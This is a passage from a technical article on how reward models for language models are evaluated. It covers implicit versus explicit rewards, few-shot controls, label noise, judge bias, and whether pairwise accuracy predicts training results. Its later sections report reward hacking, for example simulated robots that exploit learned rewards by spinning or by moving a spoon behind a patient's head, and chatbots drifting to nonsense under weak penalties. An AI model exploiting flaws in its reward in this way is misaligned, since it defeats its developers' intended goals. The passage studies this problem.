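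That was the largest gain in any of the 24 transfers. The average gain was 0.9 points, and some results got worse. When the researchers repeated the HelpSteer3 experiment with Qwen models, ANCHOR lowered accuracy on Anthropic Helpful from 59.4% to 56.8%. Even the Qwen model trained on the original labels scored only 58.4% there, so the two datasets probably reflect somewhat different preferences. Preserving the model's features doesn't determine which of them matter for the preferences in the new dataset.

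Training on a different dataset sometimes gives better results. A Llama student trained on RAIL, a dataset about harmlessness, scored 95.7% on another dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, while the student trained on PKU-SafeRLHF scored 90.8%. The average gap of 6.4 points therefore combines some large losses with a few gains.

### Why two similar reward models generalise differently

Even with the same training data, small differences in design affect which rule a reward model learns. Razin and colleagues compared explicit reward models, which have a separate layer for the score, with implicit ones, which use the language model's own probabilities, as FSPO does. Write h(x, y) for the list of numbers that the network computes after reading prompt x and response y, and u for the weights of the score layer. Then

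explicit score = u · h(x, y)

implicit score = β × ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

where π and π_ref are the response's probabilities under the trained model and under the original one. Both kinds of reward model start from the same language model and minimise the same Bradley-Terry loss.

To see why they differ, take one training step on a pair in which A is the preferred response and B the rejected one, and suppose that the step leaves h unchanged. The explicit score of some other response C to the same prompt changes by

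step size × (probability given to the wrong answer) × h(C) · (h(A) − h(B))

C's score therefore rises if the network represents C as more like A than like B. Responses with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so a step that favours "Certainly" will usually favour "Of course" too.

The implicit score also depends on the exact words. Raising the probability that an answer starts with "Certainly" takes probability away from other openings, including "Of course". Training can therefore lower the score of a response that means the same as the preferred one. Razin and colleagues prove that for one-word answers, again with h held fixed, the scores of any two answers that never appeared in training change by the same amount. The implicit model therefore can't learn to prefer either, and its accuracy on such pairs stays at exactly 50%.

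They tested this with prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses that agree, which were always preferred, and four that disagree. After training, both explicit and implicit reward models were right on every pair of these responses. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit models were right on only about 2% of pairs. That is far below chance, so the implicit models had come to favour disagreement in almost any new wording. This test is unusually severe because the training data contained only eight responses. The difference was smaller after training on UltraFeedback. Implicit models scored 64.6% on held-out pairs, about 11 points below the explicit models, and 60.2% after paraphrasing or translation, about 6 points below.

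Razin and colleagues found evidence against an older explanation for the weakness of implicit models. According to that explanation, implicit models have a harder job because they use the same probabilities to judge answers and to write them, and writing a correct answer is often harder than recognising one. The test used a puzzle in which the answer is a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. Such routes are easy to check but can be very hard to find. Implicit models recognised 99.3% of the correct routes in new test pairs, compared with 98.0% for explicit models, even though they couldn't write a single correct route.

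A model can give a correct answer a higher implicit score than before and still almost never write it, because the score depends on how much the answer's probability has changed from its original value. With β = 1, making the answer 2.7 times as probable raises its score by one point. If the original probability was one in a billion, the new probability is still only 2.7 in a billion.

After training on UltraFeedback, implicit models scored 72.0% on maths and code, about ten points above the explicit models. Razin and colleagues do not explain this result. After training on maths, both kinds of model were close to chance on chat and code.

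These results suggest testing FSPO on paraphrased query responses while leaving the examples unchanged. Its examples and queries contain responses from the same language models, so a user's preferred responses may share phrases as well as a viewpoint. The test would show how much of FSPO's accuracy depends on the shared wording.

### Examples have to overcome the old rule

In a few-shot test, a reward model starts with rules like these and has to give up any that conflict with the new preference. This may take only a few examples. When Clymer and colleagues replaced six of the 650 pairs in a training set with pairs from the test task, the results often changed completely, for instance on whether the model preferred responses that repeat a user's mistake.

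The exception was a model trained on pairs that always favoured the shorter response. It still chose shorter responses when 65 of the 650 training pairs were replaced with pairs that favoured the longer one. (One sentence in the paper lists this test set among those where six pairs were enough, apparently by mistake.) In a run with about half as many replacements, the training loss still fell almost to zero, so the model had probably memorised the replacement pairs and kept preferring shorter responses, much as Verhoeven and colleagues' models did with short preferred answers.

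This isn't quite a few-shot test, because 585 of the pairs still supported the old rule. But a reward model in a few-shot test has usually trained on thousands of earlier pairs, and its confidence in the old rule may be very high.

An ideal learner would need only a few more examples to overturn a strong prior. Suppose a model assigns 99% probability to a new user preferring longer answers and 1% to the user preferring shorter ones. If 90% of a user's choices match their preference, each choice of a shorter answer is nine times as likely from somebody who prefers short answers. Three such choices move the odds from 99 to 1 in favour of longer answers to 729 to 99 in favour of shorter ones, a probability of about 88%. A model that starts at 99.99% would need five such choices to favour shorter answers. If a real reward model still applies its old rule after 50 examples that consistently contradict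 it, the learning method has failed to use the information in those examples.

A reward model can also become more accurate by giving up an old rule, without learning the new preference. If the old rule is right on 30% of a new user's query pairs, a model that drops it and guesses at random will be right on about 50%.

| Effect of the examples | Pairs where the old rule is right | Pairs where the old rule is wrong | All pairs |
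|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| The model drops the old rule and guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The model reverses the old rule | 0% | 100% | 70% |
| The model learns the new preference | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The model gains 20 points by guessing and 40 by reversing its old choices. A tester can detect both by running the model without examples, then reporting results separately for the query pairs it got right and those it got wrong.

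Even without separate scores, reversing every original choice gives a useful baseline. With 32 examples, agreement with User 3 reached 76.4%, above the 68.7% that reversal would have given. The steered Qwen model did not beat its reversal baseline on PreferenceHack's length split.

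## What a gap against a strong language model is made of

Papers on reward models often compare them with a strong general language model. If the language model scores 78% on a novel task and the reward model scores 68%, the ten-point gap may have little to do with which model is better at learning preferences. Each possible cause of the gap needs its own control.

| Possible cause of the gap | Control |
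|---|---|
| One model already favoured the preference | Test both without examples |
| One model learns more from the labels | Shuffle the examples' labels, then reverse them |
| One model understands the responses better | State the criterion in words, so that neither has to infer it |
| One model started from a better language model | Build both from the same base model |
| One model has already seen the test pairs | Write fresh pairs |
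| One model shares habits with the model that made the labels | Use human labels |
| The prompt suits one model better | Try several prompts, and show the responses in both orders |

### A ten-point lead, taken apart

Here is an invented example with 1,000 query pairs. In the "shuffled" row, the models get the usual examples with their labels mixed up, so the labels carry no information about the preference.

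| | Reward model | Language model | Language model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 55% | 74% | 19 points |
| Examples with shuffled labels | 57% | 75% | 18 points |
| Examples with correct labels | 68% | 78% | 10 points |

The language model is 19 points ahead before seeing any examples, so it either already favoured the right preference or judges the responses better. Seeing the examples' text and format helps both models slightly. Correct labels then add 11 points for the reward model and 3 for the language model, which reduces the language model's lead by 8 points.

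Stating the criterion helps to explain the remaining ten. Suppose that the reward model scores 70% with the criterion in its prompt and the language model scores 82%. The reward model does almost as well with examples as with the criterion itself, so inferring the preference isn't its main problem. It is worse at applying the criterion to the responses. (Training can reverse this kind of gap: the context-aware model of Pitis and colleagues beat larger language models on RPR.)

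The reward model gains more from the labels, but the language model still predicts this person's choices from these examples more accurately.

The reward model's larger gain doesn't show that it is the better learner, because the language model had less room to improve. If the person's choices are so inconsistent that no model can score above 80%, the language model gained 3 of the 5 points available to it, or 60%, and the reward model gained 11 of 23, or 48%. If the ceiling is 100%, the language model's share is only 12% and the reward model's is 26%. The shares are equal at a ceiling of about 82%, so we can't tell which model made better use of the labels without knowing the ceiling.

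The two models may also have learned different things. If the person mostly wants correct answers, the reward model could gain 11 points by learning that, while the language model favoured correct answers from the start. The language model's 3-point gain would then come from learning the person's less obvious preferences. A task on which both models score 50% without examples, such as a reversal benchmark, removes the language model's head start and gives both models the same room to improve.

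Sample size matters more here than for a single score, because the eight-point difference between the gains is calculated from four accuracies. The standard error of that difference is up to 2.9 points with 1,000 query pairs. It could be 6.4 points with 200 pairs, in which case the difference might well be due to chance.

### Shuffled and reversed labels

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) provides the best-known evidence on shuffling labels. It tested 12 language models on classification and multiple-choice tasks, usually with 16 labelled examples in the prompt. When random labels replaced the correct ones, accuracy typically fell by 0 to 5 points, and most of the benefit of the examples remained. The models seemed to learn mainly what kind of text to expect, what the possible answers were and how to format them.

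One of the models, MetaICL, had extra training in using examples from its prompt. It lost only 0.1 to 0.9 points, and Min and colleagues suggest that this training had in effect taught it to ignore the labels. This resembles the memorisation problem, and reward models such as FSPO may learn to do the same because they train in a similar way.

The tasks in these experiments were familiar ones, such as recognising hate speech, so the models already had some idea of the right answers. The results therefore don't show that language models can't learn from labels. A new person's taste is less familiar, so shuffling the labels should lower accuracy much more if a model is learning that taste from them. If shuffling makes little difference, either the preference wasn't new to the model or the model isn't using the labels.

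Reversing every label is a stricter control, because the labels stay informative but mean the opposite. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Jerry Wei and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 16 examples per class. Answers were scored against the original labels, so a model that followed the reversed ones should score below 50%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, and the largest ordinary version of Google's PaLM fell to 31%. Smaller models and versions of PaLM trained to follow instructions mostly stayed at or above the level of guessing. Most language-model judges have also had instruction training, so they too may keep applying their usual standards when the examples contradict them.

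More recent results on reversed labels are mixed. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 69.5% accuracy without examples, 79.3% with eight correct ones and 52.8% with eight reversed ones. On two sets of film reviews, its accuracy fell from over 90% to about 48%. Fully adopting the reversed rule would have taken it below 10%, so the reversed examples had disrupted the old rule without replacing it. The paper concludes that small models cannot reverse their labels, mainly because it found an "override rate" of exactly zero. That rate would be zero for any model, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and the reversed one, which is impossible.

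By contrast, *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models it tested, including two with just over a billion parameters, could learn reversed labels on some kinds of task. The number of examples probably explains part of the disagreement. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that a language model needed substantially more examples to adopt reversed labels than to adopt a persona. Results also depend on the method. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), prompting alone worked poorly with reversed labels, and training on the examples worked much better.

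Reversing the labels can help explain the language model's three-point gain in the invented example. The model might be near its ceiling with correct labels, but its accuracy can still drop a lot when they are reversed. If accuracy falls from 75% to 30%, the model uses the labels well and the ceiling probably explains the small gain. If accuracy stays at 73%, the model is barely using them.

### Shuffling without changing anything else

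A careless shuffle can bias a model's answers as well as remove information. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six small language models eight examples that all had the same label, such as "cat", and then a description of a dog. Accuracy was 12% or lower, compared with 51 to 86% when the labels were balanced. One model, Qwen3-8B, scored 42% with seven "cat" labels and one "dog" label, but 0% with eight "cat" labels.

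For preference pairs, the labels are usually "first" and "second". If a tester assigns them to four examples by coin flip, about one prompt in eight will have four identical labels. The model may then repeat that label for every query, and its accuracy will fall towards 50% for reasons unrelated to the preference. That would make the shuffled score too low and the benefit of correct labels look too large.

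Rearranging the existing labels keeps the balance, but two "first" and two "second" labels have only six arrangements, and one of them is the correct one. A sixth of the "shuffled" prompts would therefore have every label correct, and another sixth would have every label reversed. The other four arrangements have exactly two correct labels, so a tester should use only those.

The balance of labels can also affect a judge that labels each answer "yes" or "no" separately. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, used Llama 3.1 8B to judge answers to questions about videos. With two "yes" and two "no" examples, it accepted about 55% of the answers in one dataset, close to the 56.5% in their human reference labels. With three "yes" examples and one "no", it accepted 86%. Three "no" examples and one "yes" had almost no effect. The evidence is limited because only one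 set of examples had mostly "yes" labels, and that set also contained a different mix of questions.

The text of the examples should also stay the same. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) argues that rewording an example can make it less useful even if its label remains correct. In tests of models that take audio input, *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) shuffled the labels among the existing recordings. The models still produced answers in the right format, and the paper concludes that they used the examples mostly to learn the format and the possible answers.

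A gain from examples is hard to interpret without such a control. *Noise-Response Calibration* (2026) reports that 20 examples raised the average scores of three language-model judges by three to four points. GPT-4o went from 48.3% to 52.3%, and GPT-5-nano went from 48.7% to 51.5%. These gains are about the size of the language model's gain in the invented example, but the scores don't show how much of the improvement came from the labels. The judges date from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may gain more or less.

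### Hidden labels, lucky examples and the order of responses

A few-shot score can depend on many more labels than the prompt contains. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) pointed out that researchers often choose a prompt's wording by testing it on a large labelled set. They compared this with choosing a prompt using only the five available examples. Across nine language models, the prompts chosen without extra labels scored 5 to 7 points below the best prompt on a test of factual knowledge.

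If the reward model's developers in the invented example had used 500 labelled pairs from the new task to choose its settings, its 68% would have taken 508 labels, counting the eight examples in the prompt. The fair comparison would then be with a language model whose developers had also used 508 labels. Perez and colleagues recommend counting validation labels this way. Unequal tuning can also favour the language model, if somebody tries 20 prompts for it and only one configuration of the reward model.

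Reporting the best result from several draws of examples has a similar effect. In the video experiments, Ahmad and colleagues tested five different examples, putting one in the prompt each time. The question-answering system's measured accuracy ranged from 53.1% to 71.2%. The best example appeared to improve accuracy by 16.1 points over no example, but the average improvement was 5.9 points and was not statistically significant. With a standard deviation of 6.8 points, the best of five draws will on average be about eight points above the mean, which alone could produce most of a ten-point gap.

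Language-model judges are usually given both responses at once, and they may favour whichever comes first. Ordinary reward models score each response separately, so they don't have this problem. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) shows how large the effect can be. It corrects an earlier version of the paper, in which a small network used a language model's internal states to pick the preferred response 95.2% of the time, but the preferred response always came first. In the corrected test, the network scored 94.9% when the preferred response came first and 19.2% when it came second.

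The same network would score 57.1% with the order chosen at random. When Kirin ran every pair in both orders and averaged the two scores, accuracy was 64.7%. A tester who shows each pair to a language model only once, even in random order, could therefore underestimate the model's accuracy by several points, making a comparison with a reward model unfair.

Truncating long prompts can also remove the text that matters. In the dataset that Kirin used, replies come at the end of a conversation. Earlier tests of another classifier cut text from the end to stay within a length limit, which left the two inputs identical in 8.1% of pairs. The scoring rule counted these pairs as errors, lowering accuracy by about four points. A few-shot prompt with eight pairs of full-length responses could easily exceed the same limit.

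### Test pairs that are not really new

A language model's training text may include public benchmarks, and a reward model may also have trained on the same pairs or slightly altered copies of them. Kirin found an extreme case of this too. The earlier version had turned every preference pair into two mirror-image items, then divided the items at random between training and testing. A simple classifier scored 84.5% on that split, but 61.5% when both items from a pair were kept on the same side, even though it then had far more training data.

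To check whether a language model's lead comes partly from familiarity with the test, a tester can write new pairs in the same way as the old ones and run both models on them. Suppose the language model falls from 78% to 73% while the reward model stays at 68%. The new pairs are probably not harder, or the reward model would have done worse too. Half of the ten-point gap would then come from the language model's familiarity with the test. In a few-shot test, the new pairs should also come from new people, since a model might have seen the original people's other choices.

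### Starting from a better language model

Most of a reward model's knowledge comes from the language model it started as. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, trained 40 language models of 0.5 to 10 billion parameters on the same preference data and tested them on RewardBench. Replacing a Llama 3 model, the usual choice at the time, with the best model of similar size improved the score by 3 to 14% in relative terms. A 14% improvement on a score of 70% would be about ten points.

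The stage at which developers turn a language model into a reward model matters as well. These scores come from versions of Llama 3.1 8B that then had the same reward training:

| Starting version | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Original model, trained to predict text | 72.9% |
| After training on example conversations | 84.2% |
| After further training on preferences | 81.6% |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 80.2% |

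The difference between the top two rows is 11.3 points, more than the whole gap in the invented example. Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that the later stages slightly damage other abilities, though they had few models to check this on. RewardBench tests familiar preferences without examples, so the results reflect general judgement and do not show which base model learns fastest from a few labels.

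A simple control is to prompt the reward model's own base model with the same examples. Suppose the base model scores 60% as a judge in the invented example. The reward model's training then added eight points, and the larger language model leads the base model by 18 points. The method works, but it doesn't make up for starting from a weaker model. Applying it to the larger model would test the method better than comparing the two existing systems.

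*Opening LLM Judges* (2026) compares two versions of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. One left the model unchanged and fitted 41 numbers to its internal signals, while the other retrained all 23.6 billion weights. Both used the same 3,349 human labels and were tested on the same 590 items. The version with 41 fitted numbers did better, and neither the base model nor the amount of data can explain the difference, because both were the same. The researchers tried only one recipe for retraining, so a better one might reverse the result.

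### What wrong labels do to a score

Some of the test labels will be wrong. People misread responses, press the wrong button or change their minds. Let a be the share of pairs on which the model picks the response that the person really prefers, and let q be the share of labels that are correct. The model's choice matches the label in two cases:

1. The model and the label are both right, which happens on a × q of the pairs if their mistakes are unrelated.
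2. The model and the label are both wrong, which happens on (1 − a)(1 − q). With only two responses, they must then have picked the same one.

The measured accuracy is therefore

measured accuracy = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

For q = 0.8 and a = 0.9, the score is 0.72 + 0.02 = 74%, so a model that is right on 90% of the pairs appears to be wrong on 26% of them. A perfect model would score 80%, and a model that guesses would still score 50%.

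Rearranging the formula gives the true accuracy:

a = (measured accuracy − (1 − q)) / (2q − 1)

If 80% of the labels in the invented example are correct, the reward model's measured accuracy of 68% corresponds to a true accuracy of 80%, and the language model's 78% to 96.7%. The true gap is then 16.7 points, because this much label noise shrinks every difference in accuracy to 60% of its true size. Correcting for the noise enlarges the standard errors in the same proportion, so it does not make the result more certain.

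To estimate q, a tester can ask the same person to judge some pairs again. If the mistakes on the two occasions are unrelated, the answers will agree on q² + (1 − q)² of the pairs, which is 68% for q = 0.8. Asking a second person works only if there is a right answer that both should give, since people may disagree about personal preferences because their tastes differ. The two annotators in the video study judged whether answers were correct, and they agreed on 85% of one dataset, which would make each of them right about 92% of the time.

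The formula covers only the labels on the query pairs, but the labels on the examples may be wrong too. If each label has an 80% chance of being correct, all eight will be correct in only 17% of prompts. These errors will hurt a model that treats every example as certain more than one that allows for mistakes.

### Testing where two models disagree

The accuracy gap between two models comes entirely from the pairs on which they choose differently, just as the effect of examples comes entirely from the predictions they change. In the invented example, if the models' mistakes were unrelated, they would choose differently on about 400 of the 1,000 query pairs. The language model would be right on about 250 of these and the reward model on about 150, and the difference of 100 pairs is the ten-point gap. The person would need to label only those 400 pairs to measure it.

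Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, take this further and look for the strongest disagreements. They took 1,000 prompts from existing benchmarks, rewritten to reduce the chance that a model had seen them, and collected five responses to each from a pool of 20 language models. Ten reward models scored all the responses, and the researchers rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1. For two reward models and a pair of responses, the discrepancy is

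discrepancy = |difference between the first model's scores − difference between the second model's scores|

Suppose one reward model scores two responses 0.9 and 0.4, a difference of 0.5, and another scores them 0.3 and 0.6, a difference of −0.3. The discrepancy between the models is then 0.8. For each of the 45 pairs of reward models, the researchers kept the ten pairs of responses with the largest discrepancies. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose the better response in each of these 450 pairs, and the researchers used the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the results into a ranking. Judging every possible pair would have taken 10,000 decisions.

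The best reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, agreed with Claude on 91.6% of its pairs, and the worst, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, agreed on 24.9%. When two models choose differently, Claude agrees with only one of them, so the average rate has to be close to 50% however good the models are. The average across the ten models was 49.9%. The method shows which model is better on the disputed pairs but not how accurate any of them is in general, so the worst model isn't necessarily wrong most of the time.

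The ranking differed substantially from the one on RewardBench 2, where the last-placed model did much better. Luo and colleagues take this as evidence that fixed benchmarks can overestimate how well a model generalises. Their rescaling may also have contributed to the difference. If a reward model gives one response an extremely low score, rescaling leaves all its other scores close together. The largest discrepancies will then be on pairs where its opponent is very confident, and the opponent is more likely to be right on those. Repeating the test with each model's scores converted to ranks would show how much this matters.

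For a novel task, the same search could compare a reward model with a language model after both have seen the examples. The person whose preference defines the task should judge the pairs on which the two models disagree. In one published case, the question was what happens if a lemming jumps off a cliff. A Skywork model preferred the shorter answer and Claude preferred the longer one. Both answers explain that lemming mass suicide is a myth, and plenty of people would agree with Skywork's choice.

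### Shared mistakes and favouritism

When a language model supplies the labels, another language model may agree with it for the wrong reasons. Both may like confident wording, for instance. For any two-way choice,

measured accuracy = 1 − (share where the model is wrong) − (share where the label is wrong) + 2 × (share where both are wrong)

Suppose the labels are wrong on 20% of pairs, and a reward model and a language model are each wrong on 20% too. A model's score is how often it agrees with the labels. If the reward model's mistakes are unrelated to the labels' mistakes, it and the labels are both wrong on 4% of pairs, and it scores 68%. If the language model makes half of the labels' mistakes, it and the labels are both wrong on 10%, and it scores 80%. The two models are equally accurate, but the language model appears to lead by 12 points. A score above q, the accuracy of the labels,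 is a warning sign, because a model can't reach it unless it shares some of the labels' mistakes.

Luo and colleagues provide some evidence that language models disagree with people on the same pairs. Three researchers judged 200 of the disputed pairs, and their majority agreed with Claude on 94.5% and with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 92.5%. Claude disagreed with the majority on 11 pairs and Gemini on 15, but the two models disagreed with each other on only 10, so they must have both disagreed with the majority on eight. If their disagreements with the majority were unrelated, the expected number would be less than one.

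Claude and Gemini could share habits that people don't have, or the human majority could have been wrong on those eight pairs and both models right. Asking more people about the pairs would help distinguish these explanations. In either case, the high agreement between the judges is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because three language models with the same habits would agree just as often.

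Labels described as human can include a language model's decisions. In the study by Ahmad and colleagues, two people labelled each answer, and Claude Opus 4.7 decided the cases where they disagreed. In one dataset, it decided 30 of the 200 answers and sided with the more lenient person. The researchers reasonably point out that this makes their finding of excessive leniency more conservative. But in a comparison between Claude and a reward model, using Claude's decisions as labels could favour Claude.

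Favouritism towards related models is a narrower problem, in which a judge prefers responses written by itself or by a model from the same family. Those responses may simply be better, so measuring favouritism requires knowing how often people prefer them. Suppose people choose family A's response over family B's 55% of the time, a judge from family A chooses it 65% of the time, and a judge from family B chooses it 50% of the time. Compared with people, the first judge favours its own family by ten percentage points and the second by five. If both judges had chosen family A's response 65% of the time, a shared preference for its style would be a better explanation.

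This kind of favouritism could have contributed to GPT-4o's 3.91% on PreferenceHack's length split, because GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model from the same family, wrote all the rejected summaries. But Qwen, from a different company, scored even lower when judging without examples, so a score this low can occur without favouritism. A tester could settle this by having a model from a third family write both responses in every pair and a person choose between them.

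## Whether accuracy on preference pairs predicts good training results

A ten-point gap in pairwise accuracy matters only if it affects output quality when developers use the reward models for selection or training. A reward model sometimes gets nearly every test pair right but is still useless for training.

### Accurate rewards and failing robots

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks: moving the tip of the robot's arm to a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. For each task, the reward model learned from 52,326 preference pairs, which a program labelled using the simulator's true reward. The robots then practised for a million steps with either the learned reward or the true one. The success rates are averages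 over three runs.

| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

These failures came from the learned reward, not the training algorithm. On all three tasks, the learned reward gave a higher score to the robots trained on it than to the successful robots trained on the true reward. On the reaching task, the robot trained on the learned reward folded its arm and spun very fast, which scored 45.0, compared with 3.4 for the robot that reached the target.

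The test pairs did not reveal the problem because of how Tien and colleagues made them. They recorded a competent controller with different amounts of random movement mixed in. The 1,770 test pairs are all the possible pairs of 60 new recordings. A reward model can rank such recordings well by distinguishing skilled from clumsy movement, and none of the recordings is likely to show an arm spinning at full speed.

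The feeding task shows what went wrong more precisely. Let x be the distance from the mouth to the spoon, positive in front of the face and negative behind it. The true reward favours a small distance in either direction, while the learned reward favoured a small value of x:

true reward = −|x|, learned reward = −x

These formulas include only position. The two rewards rank the spoons the same way in any pair where both are in front of the face, as they were in most recordings. With the spoon 30 cm behind the mouth, the true reward is −30 and the learned reward is +30, higher than for a spoon in the mouth. A robot trained on the learned reward therefore moves the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

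Higher accuracy didn't reliably improve training results. When Tien and colleagues added noise to the labels, some models with 99.5% accuracy on held-out pairs produced robots that performed worse than those from models with 98.5% accuracy that had trained on less data. Changing the inputs helped more. Success on the reaching task improved greatly when they removed inputs that don't affect the true reward, such as joint speeds. Performance on the scratching task improved greatly when they added an input that recorded whether the robot had just scratched the itch. They also tried penalising behaviour unlike the recordings, but the robot exploited flaws in the penalty and did even worse.

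A more direct remedy is to label the robot's new behaviour as it practises. Hejna and Sadigh's system collected labels this way, so a person or program could reject a spinning arm soon after it appeared.

### How optimisation finds the mistakes

The same thing can happen to a chatbot. Suppose one response in 1,000 is nonsense that the reward model scores two points above all the others, whose scores are about equal. Only about 0.2% of random pairs contain such a response, so the flaw lowers pairwise accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points, far too little to notice in a test of 1,000 pairs.

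Picking the highest-scoring of 16 responses returns nonsense whenever at least one of them is nonsense, which happens 1.6% of the time. With 1,000 responses, it happens 63% of the time. Reinforcement learning can have a stronger effect. Under the exp(r/β) formula from the discussion of length penalties, the trained chatbot writes nonsense 0.7% of the time at β = 1. Lowering β weakens the penalty for moving away from the original chatbot, and the rate rises to 5% at β = 0.5 and 75% at β = 0.25. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives a general result of this kind, in which the effect of an imperfect reward grows exponentially as the penalty weakens.

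A reward model fitted to a few examples is especially vulnerable to reward hacking, because different weights can fit the same examples. In the earlier example with brevity and warmth, the three labelled pairs were consistent with a weight on warmth of either −0.5 or 0.4. A chatbot trained with the negative weight would become as cold as the penalty allowed, even if the user likes warmth. Cai and colleagues warn that personalisation can make reward hacking worse because each user's reward depends on limited and possibly narrow feedback.

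### Nine chatbots rated by people

The most direct check is to train chatbots with different reward models and ask people which chatbot they prefer. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) did this with nine reward models to validate a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations. The models are now old, but the experiment is still unusual for using human votes on the trained chatbots.

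The researchers sampled 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and each reward model scored all 128,000 responses. For each prompt, the response a reward model scored highest became the preferred one, and a response at a randomly chosen rank became the rejected one. The researchers then trained nine copies of Llama on the resulting pairs using direct preference optimisation (DPO). Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes comparing the chatbots' answers, without knowing which chatbot had written which answer.

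The best chatbot, trained with a reward model called Athene-RM-70B, scored 1,216 on the Arena's scale, and the untrained Llama scored 1,178. A 38-point lead on that scale means winning about 55% of comparisons. Four of the nine trained chatbots scored slightly below the untrained one, at 1,172 to 1,176, though their margins of error overlap with its own.

Accuracy on human preference pairs was the best predictor of these scores, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the researchers gave each reward model a score close to its accuracy on its weakest category of prompts. They suggest that training can exploit a weakness in any category, so strength elsewhere doesn't make up for it. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the results.

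How well a reward model ranked whole chatbots had almost no value for predicting training results. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, a blog post on the same study, reports that on hard prompts, the reward model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked 20 chatbots almost exactly as people did (a correlation of 0.95) but chose the preferred response in only 56.6% of pairs. Ranking chatbots averages over thousands of pairs, which cancels many of the mistakes, whereas training uses the individual choices. A rule that favours longer responses scored 59.8% on the same prompts, higher than three of the nine reward models.

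Nine reward models are too few to establish how well accuracy predicts training results. The 95% interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers compared many measures over many categories, so the best one would look good partly by luck. The negative result for RewardBench is also uncertain, because they had chosen popular reward models that did well on it, and small differences in score among similar models are weak evidence of how well each would work in training. DPO also learns from responses collected in advance, so it has less opportunity to expose new flaws in the reward model than reinforcement learning, in which the chatbot keeps generating new responses to score.

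### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* covers both uses of a reward model. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots, which makes it less likely that a model has seen them. Five of its six categories use sets of four responses, so chance accuracy is 25%. The sixth, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A model does well on Ties if it scores every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one right answer over another.

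| Model | Kind | Overall | Precise instructions | Maths | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 84.1 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 98.4 |
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | Judge | 82.1 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 96.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge | 79.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 80.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Judge | 76.5 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 86.2 |

These were among the leading scores when Malik and colleagues published the table, but the judges date from 2025 and newer ones may well do better. An 8-billion-parameter reward model led overall, although Gemini scored 12 points higher on maths. The lead on precise instructions means little, because that category has only 160 prompts and a standard error of almost four points. Part of Skywork's large lead over Gemini on staying on topic could come from length and formatting, the main cues that *UNMASK* found in that category.

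To test selection, Malik and colleagues had a chatbot called Tulu 3 8B SFT write 16 responses to each prompt in seven other benchmarks. For each prompt, they then used each of 113 reward models to select the response it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's score on *RewardBench 2* and the quality of the responses it selected was 0.87. They had also tried stronger chatbots, but those got too many answers right for the choice of response to matter much.

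They trained the same chatbot separately with each of 17 reward models, using a reinforcement learning method called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Before training, the chatbot averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. The table shows five of the 17 reward models. Its two columns of results cover different sets of tasks, so scores can only be compared within a column.

| Reward model | *RewardBench 2* | Best of 16 | After PPO |
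|---|---|---|---|
| Built from Tulu | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Built from Tulu, different training prompts | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Built from Tulu, high learning rate | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Built from Tulu, reversed labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

The last reward model had the highest benchmark score of the 17 and made the best selections, but training with it barely improved the chatbot. Training with the one that scored 49.8 on the benchmark produced a chatbot almost as good as the best.

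Across all 17 reward models, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.7 between the benchmark score and the result of PPO, but nearly all of it comes from two very bad models. Among the 15 that scored above 40, the correlation is about −0.3, which could easily be chance, while the correlation with best-of-16 results is still about 0.7. The benchmark would therefore have given a developer some help in choosing among those 15 models for best-of-16 selection, but no useful help in choosing one for PPO training.

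### Why selection and training give different answers

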